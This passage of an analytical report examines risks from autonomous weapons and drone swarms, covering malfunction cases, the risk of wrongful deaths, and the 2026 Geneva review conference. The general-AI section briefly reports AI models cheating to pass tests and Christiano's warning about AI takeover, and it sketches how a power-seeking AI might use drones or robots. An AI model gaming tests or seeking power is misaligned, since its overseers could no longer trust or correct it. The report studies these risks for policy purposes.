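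The trial also shows that officials can use terms for human control loosely. The Pentagon official said that people were "on the loop" because the drones could find and attack a target by themselves, but a commander confirmed the choice. A person who must confirm each target is usually said to be "in the loop". If the drones had been free to attack whenever nobody objected in time, the white pickups would have been in much greater danger.

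A commander who had time to look saved them, in a trial where everybody was watching for mistakes. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this protection would weaken in a long campaign. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day, of which 10 are wrong. If its supervisors catch nine of the 10, one wrong attack a day still gets through, and if they are tired and catch only half, five do.

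### Guns and boats that moved without warning

In October 2007, a computerized anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African training exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Early accounts described the gun's software as a possible cause, but the defence minister later blamed a mechanical failure. The soldiers nearby could see that something was wrong, but a rapid-fire cannon can do this much harm in seconds, before anyone can shut it off.

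If the minister was right, the accident had little to do with autonomy, though people often cite it as a warning about robots. A gun with a broken part can be just as dangerous when a person aims it. The accident does show how much damage one weapon with plenty of ammunition and a high rate of fire can do, since it killed more people than all the other malfunctions in this section combined.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials hurried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the first on its right side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described this as apparently the first prominent collision between drone vessels. It was one of two accidents the Navy had with autonomous boats that summer.

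In the second accident, a few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain went into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. Two companies had built the vessels in the collision, and a third, L3Harris, supplied autonomous software for some of the boats in the program. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

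The collision is a small, harmless example of interaction between machines. Each boat's fault would have mattered less on an empty sea. Both boats also belonged to the same navy, whose engineers could in principle examine all the software in advance, as engineers from two hostile navies could not. The accident lends very little support to the escalation argument, because one boat was simply in the other's way and the two did not respond to each other in a growing exchange.

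### Two drone shows in Australia

Light shows put far more drones in the air at once than any known attack by a coordinated group, and they are unusually well documented because a civil agency investigates their accidents. They are only a partial guide to military swarms, because the drones mostly follow flight paths computed beforehand and so make few decisions as a group.

On 14 July 2023, a pilot in Melbourne launched 500 drones for a show over the harbour. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2025), the pilot soon saw that several were out of position, and the control computer also showed error messages. The swarm then moved automatically towards the show area, the errors became more severe, and hundreds of drones ended up in the water.

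The wind had exceeded the drones' limits. The control software did not alert pilots when that happened, according to the bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*. The operator also had no system to ensure that its pilots could use all the software's features. The night before, the crew had prepared only ten drones for a limited test. The company now flies a single drone to test the wind before each show and requires two approved pilots.

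This is one of the most useful examples of the step "failure to stop it", even though no one intended harm. The pilot noticed the problem early, but the program's next stage began anyway. A designer could reverse that default by keeping the group in place until a person confirms that enough drones are in position. An army might not want this in an attack, because a group that waits is easier to shoot down.

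On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing at Sydney's Vivid festival when many left their formation in front of the crowd. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six came down on land or structures, including a bridge. Nobody was injured. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unexpected change in the radio environment after take-off, which made some drones' position estimates less reliable. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour*, the affected drones' failsafes activated and the main fleet landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau opened an investigation into the loss of the 89 drones.

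About 91 percent of the drones got through radio interference that hit the group in mid-flight, which is encouraging for designs in which each drone carries its own safeguard and can use it without coordinating with the group. But the interference, apparently accidental, still brought down 89 drones in front of a crowd. Six missed the water, and on a different flight path they could have hit people.

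Two robotics academics argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that companies and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and discuss far less what an autonomous aircraft should do after one. A civil drone should usually find a safe place to land. If an armed drone lands, the enemy may capture its explosives and software, so its designers have a reason to make it carry on after a failure.

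### The failures by cause

Most of these accidents had more than one cause, so sorting them takes some judgement. The Tornado case, for instance, involved both a misidentification and too much trust in the machine. The table also includes the network failure during the OFFSET exercise.

| Main cause | Case | How it ended | Harm | Step it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | White pickups, Pentagon trial, 2026 | Commanders refused the targets | None | Divergence |
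| Over-trust, after a misidentification | Patriot and British Tornado, 2003 | The missile hit | Two airmen killed | Delegation and divergence |
| Software fault, with the battery in the wrong mode | Patriot and US Navy fighter, 2003 | The missile hit | One pilot killed | Divergence and failure to stop |
| Software fault, with human error | Towed US Navy drone boat, 2025 | The support boat capsized | Captain thrown overboard | Divergence |
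| Interaction between machines | Collision of US Navy drone boats, 2025 | The boats crashed | No reported injuries | Divergence |
| Lost link | OFFSET drones, 2021 | Drones fell, and the team began a recall | No reported injuries | Failure to stop |
| Radio interference | Sydney light show, 2026 | Failsafes activated | 89 drones lost | Divergence |
| Wind, without a warning | Melbourne light show, 2023 | Drones fell | Hundreds of drones lost | Failure to stop |
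| Mechanical fault | South African gun, 2007 | The firing stopped within a short time | Nine soldiers killed | Failure to stop |

The table leaves out Zaporizhzhia, Libya and the "Terminator Mode" test because there is no sign that those weapons did anything their users didn't want. Together with the test strikes in Crimea, these cases make it hard to doubt that delegation has happened, at least with small, cheap drones in a war where both sides use jamming.

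Serious divergence and failures to stop have both happened, but almost always briefly. No case is evidence of persistence. Every machine in the table crashed, landed, ran out of things to do or stopped when people intervened, and none recharged or rearmed itself.

None of these cases shows machines pursuing an aim of their own, either. Strange movements alone would not be evidence of one, since a boat that accelerates without warning may just have received a bad command. A better sign would be a machine that changed its method when blocked and kept working towards a result that nobody had set. Software agents have done something like this in experiments and in real computer networks, but the boats, guns and light-show drones did not. The case of the pickups comes closest to a purposeful mistake, but the drones there were pursuing the aim their makers had given them, against the wrong vehicles.

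### What stays out of the public record

Militaries rarely publish details of their accidents. The Navy's collision became public because Reuters obtained videos and spoke to people familiar with the program; the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. In Melbourne, a public agency explained how a light show had failed and what the operator changed afterwards. The cases outsiders can study in detail are therefore mostly civilian, and those most relevant to armed swarms are the most likely to be missing from the public record.

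Secrecy can hide ordinary activity as well as failures. BAE did not mention in its press release about the Swedish event that the drone had chosen and hit a target. Companies looking for customers have an incentive to overstate autonomy, and may call a drone autonomous when a person made every important choice. A spokesperson for Ukraine's armed forces told Bloomberg they could not comment on Auterion's claims.

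Misidentification may be the hardest failure to detect. When a drone hits a civilian car, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an operator aimed at it, the software misidentified it or the drone missed its target. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia could examine the software because some drones had failed to explode and their makers had not encrypted the memory. Encryption is easy to add, so later cases may leave much less evidence. Misidentification by software could already have caused some of the war's civilian deaths without anyone having recognized it.

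The number of successful flights does not solve this problem. Suppose Auterion's figure of 6,000 strikes is right and none of those drones did anything seriously wrong, which no outsider has established. By the same statistical rule as before, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, so an army that made a million such strikes a year could expect up to 500 serious failures. Each of those drones also attacked alone and could hit only one target, so even a perfect record would be almost no evidence of how a group of them would behave after losing contact.

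The systems in this record are also simpler than the ones that worry people most. A Patriot battery stays where its crew puts it, and a light-show drone flies a pre-programmed route. Neither learns during a mission or copies what neighbouring units do. Their failures are good evidence about problems that more advanced machines will share, such as bad sensor readings and lost links, but poor evidence about whether those machines will also have new kinds of problems.

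Trials such as Swarm Forge could supply some of the missing data. Every target that a commander refuses is a recorded mistake that hurt nobody, so the Pentagon could publish how often its drones propose a wrong target and how often supervisors catch it, without naming the companies or revealing how the software works. Researchers could then use measured rates for a step in the argument where they now have to guess.

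## How serious experts and governments judge the risk beside present harms

Most organisations that work on autonomous weapons worry first about the people such weapons could wrongly kill today, and say little about fleets that nobody could stop. Chinese military scholars write more about wars escalating out of control, and some AI researchers expect the gravest danger to come from general AI, with or without drones. These groups are often thinking of different events, so they can rank the dangers differently without disagreeing about the facts.

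### Civilian harm and accountability

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to autonomous weapons because the people who activate them probably won't know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). It argues that the weapons could do more harm to civilians and soldiers, that they make it harder to comply with the laws of war, and that they in effect leave life-and-death decisions to machines. It adds that some AI makes the weapons even harder to predict, because the AI can respond differently to the same situation.

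This is a small, immediate loss of control. A soldier who releases a drone over a village for an hour may be able to recall it at any moment but still not know which vehicle it will hit. The ICRC's objections mainly concern two of the five steps, delegation and divergence from intent, and would hold even if every stop order worked.

The ICRC also rejects the claim that new weapons make war more humane. It observes that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better results for civilians. This is a fair reply to manufacturers' promises, but it doesn't show that autonomy made those wars worse, because we can't observe how they would have gone with simpler weapons.

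The campaign group Human Rights Watch has also warned of gaps in accountability, according to the legal news service Jurist. If a drone mistakes a farmer's truck for a missile launcher, the commander may say that nobody could have foreseen the error, and the programmer never chose the truck as a target. The farmer's family may then find that no one is responsible, even if the drone flew for only ten minutes and landed when it should have.

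Stop Killer Robots sometimes uses broader language. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying after the November 2026 conference in Geneva that delaying a binding agreement "puts civilians and humanity at risk". But the issues that the campaign lists alongside its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* mostly concern other problems, including legal, moral and humanitarian ones, racial bias, and "digital dehumanisation", the way technology can reduce the value placed on a person, and no heading covers fleets that people cannot stop.

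UN and Red Cross leaders think the danger is growing. In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, said jointly that their concerns were unchanged "but the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. On 24 November, Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council in a speech published under a title declaring that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). The title refers to how people fight wars, whereas Shi and colleagues, in similar words, warned of a risk beyond human control from machines that come to think for themselves.

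The same organisations are less certain about what has already happened. The ICRC's paper calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", but Swissinfo reports that at a press conference in Geneva the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used them. Both statements can be true if the paper uses the broad definition, which includes missile defences and landmines, and the press conference concerned newer weapons that use AI.

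### Escalation that nobody can control

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, helped found the arms-control committee to which Altmann and Sauer belong. He has long stressed the risk of conflict that nobody can foresee, because neither side can know how its weapons' software will react to the other's.

Many scholars inside China's military establishment share this worry. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and the future of warfare, written mostly by scholars from the People's Liberation Army or organisations in China's defence industry. In almost every article that discussed AI's role in escalation, the scholars argued that AI would make escalation harder to control.

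Their reasons overlap heavily with the first four steps of the long-run argument. AI speeds up operations, and armed forces may hand decisions to machines. The systems are complex and hard to explain, so they may behave unexpectedly. Some scholars fear that rivalry will push countries to deploy them before testing them properly. Others worry that countries will lose control of autonomous systems, which will then worsen a crisis, and one group writes of "infinite escalation". Several of the articles extend the fear to nuclear war, for instance because a malfunction could make nuclear command systems less reliable.

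This evidence is useful because it comes from people who work for institutions that would build or use the weapons, rather than from campaigners. People inside an army seldom gain much by doubting its doctrine, but these writers contradict the established Chinese theory that China can control a military crisis and even benefit from one.

It is weaker evidence of how common the fear is. Bresnick doesn't say how many articles discussed escalation, and scholars who choose that subject are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Bresnick also cautions that the articles are not official guidance, and found no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises.

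The scholars use "uncontrollable" mostly to describe the crisis, not the machines. Two governments can lose control of a war even while every drone obeys orders. The articles therefore support the argument about forces that trigger each other, but offer almost no support for the claim that a fleet could outlast people's efforts to stop it.

In September 2026, China's delegate told a meeting in Geneva that China favoured new rules for emerging technologies and wanted a work plan that all countries could accept, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That position is consistent with the scholars' fears, but it commits China to very little.

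### General AI as the source of the danger

Some of the most alarming judgements concern AI in general rather than weapons. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit the scoring.

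On this view, the danger comes from general AI, and unmanned systems are one of several means it might use. A power-seeking model could also break into computers, earn money or persuade people to act for it, so it would not need an army to have fielded a million drones first. A treaty on autonomous weapons would remove one of its tools but would not change the model itself. A drone that runs only an autopilot and a vehicle-recognition program is not part of this risk unless a more capable system takes control of it.

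Unmanned systems would become more important later. Like a runaway fleet, an AI that held power for a long time would depend on human workers for supplies. Robots in civilian industry could therefore matter more to a lasting takeover than armed drones, which might help to seize power or to threaten the people who still do the work.

Turchin's scenario of human extinction by drones required general AI to arrive late enough for armies to build enormous fleets of simpler machines first, while Christiano's warning depends on general AI arriving soon. The two are unlikely to be the main danger in the same decade, so adding their probabilities as if they described a single risk from unmanned systems gives a misleading total.

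Good experimental evidence supports part of Christiano's reasoning. Vaid and Gray Swan both found models that cheated to pass a test. The inference from cheating on tests to taking over is a judgement, and Christiano says "high risk" without giving a number that others could check, though he does set a short deadline.

Surveys of researchers also mostly cover AI in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some were asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 10 percent. The median was 5 percent among others who were asked for the probability that AI advances would cause such an outcome for any reason.

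Those two answers cannot both be right, because a disaster with one specific cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause. The wording alone seems to have changed the median by a factor of two. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the estimates are too unstable to use in a calculation.

The researchers in that survey also worried about nearer risks than loss of control. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, some 86 percent saw grounds for substantial or extreme concern about AI that makes false information easy to spread, and 73 percent about dangerous groups that use AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Both are forms of misuse, in which a person remains in charge.

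An Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, asked adults in 28 countries directly about autonomous weapons, and 61 percent opposed their use in war. Of those opposed, 66 percent said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable. People can hold both views and still expect the weapons to work perfectly. Neither survey asked how likely people are to lose control of unmanned systems, and both came before the AI models and most of the drone warfare described earlier.

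### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. This is the deadliest recent case that press reports connect with military AI, and it did not involve a machine escaping human control.

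Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

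Until the findings are published, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the software contributed. Outdated intelligence can mislead planners even if they use paper maps instead of software. If officers also ignored a warning, better software would not have fixed that part of the failure.

Still, the pace suggests how over-reliance could arise. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the checking and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Staff may well have prepared many of the targets in advance, which would have given them longer. But a person's approval adds less as a system proposes targets faster.

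The Minab strike counts as a case of delegation only if the press reports of over-reliance are right. The harm did not require a weapon that chose its own target, a swarm, emergent behaviour or a lost link. The strike killed about ten times as many people as all the malfunctions in the earlier table of failures combined.

Ordinary weapons under human control do far more harm still, and limits on autonomy would prevent few of the deaths they cause. At the September meeting in Geneva, the State of Palestine's delegate said that more than 73,000 Palestinians had been killed in Gaza since 2023, and spoke at length about the bombing of populated areas. France told the same meeting that improvised bombs cause more casualties every year, very often among civilians.

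### Why the two kinds of harm are hard to compare

Someone who counts only deaths so far will conclude that a long-run loss of control hardly matters. That would be a mistake in principle, because a rare disaster can be worse on average than a common one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each year brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with unmanned systems that kills ten million people. Then

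10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000

deaths a year are expected, which means that this would be the average over a very long time. In almost every actual year the number would be zero.

The trouble is that nobody can measure the chance, and the answer moves in step with it:

| Supposed yearly chance of ten million deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
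| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The first row would make the risk one of the most urgent problems in arms control, while the last would put it below many accidents that diplomats have never discussed. The historical record is too short to show which is closer to the truth. By the statistical rule used earlier for incidents, it would take about 30,000 years without such a disaster to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000. Armies have used drones by the million for only a few years, and the drones keep changing.

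Averaging people's opinions helps less than it may seem. Imagine a minister who gives 90 percent weight to an adviser who puts the yearly chance at 1 in a million and 10 percent to one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The average comes to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009

expected deaths a year, of which the pessimist supplies 1,000. If the minister cuts the pessimist's weight to 1 percent, the total falls to about 110. The result depends almost entirely on how far the minister trusts one adviser, which is the question the calculation was meant to settle.

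Some people would also refuse to rank the two harms by expected deaths. The children killed in Minab have families who can demand an explanation from a particular government. The ten million are hypothetical victims, though their deaths would be just as real if the disaster happened. A government owes something to both groups, and how much it owes can't be determined from expected deaths alone.

Ministers have to choose between measures, so it is more useful to ask what each proposed limit would do than which danger is bigger. A cheap precaution against a small risk can be a better use of money than spending on a large risk that no available measure would reduce.

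### Whether the same limits serve both

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. It proposes these rules to protect civilians and uphold the law, but most of them would also limit a fleet that had escaped human control.

| Proposed rule | Wrongful deaths today | Long-run loss of control |
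|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | Fewer attacks that surprise the user | Makes divergence from intent less likely |
| No weapons that target people | Protects civilians whom software mistakes for fighters | Leaves fleets built to attack vehicles |
| Limited types of target | Keeps weapons off cars and houses | Narrows what a faulty fleet would attack |
| Limited area | Keeps weapons away from towns | Confines a faulty fleet, if its drones know where they are |
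| Limited duration | Leaves less time for the scene to change | Ends the attack even if no stop order arrives |
| Limited scale | Repeats each error fewer times | Reduces the number of machines with the same fault |

The limits on duration and scale reduce the long-run risk most, because they cap two terms in the earlier formula for harm, the hours until the weapons stop and the number of weapons with the fault. A rule that no autonomous weapon may operate for more than an hour would protect a village market and also rule out the hypothetical border drones that recharge themselves and operate for years.

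All of this assumes that governments keep to the limits under pressure and that the timers work. A treaty written only to protect civilians might not require a timer that is independent of the rest of the software, or a test of how long a large group of systems takes to stop. Both requirements would be easy to add to a rule on duration.

Each danger also needs measures that do little about the other. It is not clear that any of the rules in the table would have saved the school in Minab, because they govern weapons that pick their own targets, and a person reportedly made the final decision there. The rules also would not stop the kind of general AI that worries Christiano, which calls for controls on how companies train and test their models. Keeping people in charge of refuelling and rearming would reduce the chance of a lasting loss of control, but would do little to prevent weapons from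 misidentifying trucks.

Concern about present harms and concern about losing control in the long run would conflict if software ever chose targets more accurately than tired or frightened pilots. Somebody who cared only about civilians today would have a reason to let it choose, while somebody worried about the long run might object that every such success makes armies more dependent on machines they cannot supervise. The ICRC sees no sign so far that new technology has brought civilians this benefit, but the conflict could become real if the software keeps improving.

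Fear of losing control over autonomous weapons cannot have taken up much time at the September meeting, although critics sometimes say that such long-run warnings draw attention away from people who are dying now. Eleven countries, including China and Peru, described their hopes for the conference in opening statements, and none mentioned machines that people would be unable to stop. Delegates had five minutes each, and New Zealand complained that dedicated talks on incendiary weapons had stalled in recent years, but it did not blame autonomous weapons or the fear of losing control of them.

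Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international work on the subject grew broader and deeper during 2025, and that discussions of autonomous weapons had spread from Geneva to New York. This is some evidence that the total supply of attention is not fixed, though it does not show how money and staff moved between subjects.

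Some proposals already address both present harms and the long-run risk. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a global commission of experts that reported in September 2025. The commission wanted people to be responsible for military AI from design to use, which would help a victim's family find out who was to blame. It also wanted to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike, which addresses the most direct of the six routes to nuclear war that Maas and colleagues describe.

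### What the Geneva conference decided

States had a chance to turn such limits into law in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. Its reason, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, is that international humanitarian law already governs how states conduct war. A senior diplomat said this position had hardened over the previous six months, and others said Washington had formally approached at least six countries for support. The United States has not rejected the talks themselves. In September its delegate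 called the convention "the best and most credible forum" for the subject and asked for a new mandate.

Washington also has a military interest that its diplomats did not give as a reason, since a country that expects to lead in a weapon has less to gain from rules that bind everyone. According to CIGI, President Trump vows in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons.

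Russia likewise holds that existing law is enough and that any decision must balance humanitarian concerns against states' legitimate defence interests. In September its delegate said that some countries and campaigners were using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans, according to the automatic transcript. Russia too said it was ready to keep discussing the subject.

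Both governments' reasons concern law and national interest, not whether autonomous weapons are safe, so they are poor evidence of how likely a loss of control is. The legal argument has some merit, because existing law already requires an attacker to call off an attack on discovering that the target is civilian. But the law doesn't specify how a commander could do that with a drone that has no antenna, like the ones at Zaporizhzhia. A specific rule on duration or recall could fill that kind of gap.

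A majority of the participating governments wanted such rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, as Jurist reports. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the idea, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

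The text weakened over the week. Løvold, who favours a treaty and is sharply critical of the result, gives the most detailed account. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. By Thursday evening the proposal's main terms had bracketed alternatives. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

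On 21 November, the conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the decision as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

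The mandate's main sentence mentions neither a long-run loss of control nor swarms. That is unsurprising, since the convention regulates particular weapons in war and has no authority over how companies train general AI. The group could still write rules that help, drawing on the elements that governments agreed in September. In August the ICRC said the draft elements reflected areas where governments' views had converged, but Løvold calls the report they later adopted heavily watered down. Sri Lanka asked in September for a ban on autonomous weapons "that operate outside human control", which might cover a fleet that nobody can call back, depending on how the drafters defined control.

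Dropping the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more for the long run than not mentioning runaway machines. A cap on duration, area or scale is a restriction, and the expert group is no longer instructed to write one. It may still write one, but any member can refuse, including the states that opposed the phrase.

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside this convention. Governments made the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions that way, and the ICRC cites both as successes. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians wherever its members fight. It would do much less to reduce the risk from two great powers' swarms meeting over a strait, because the countries most likely to own those swarms would not have joined.
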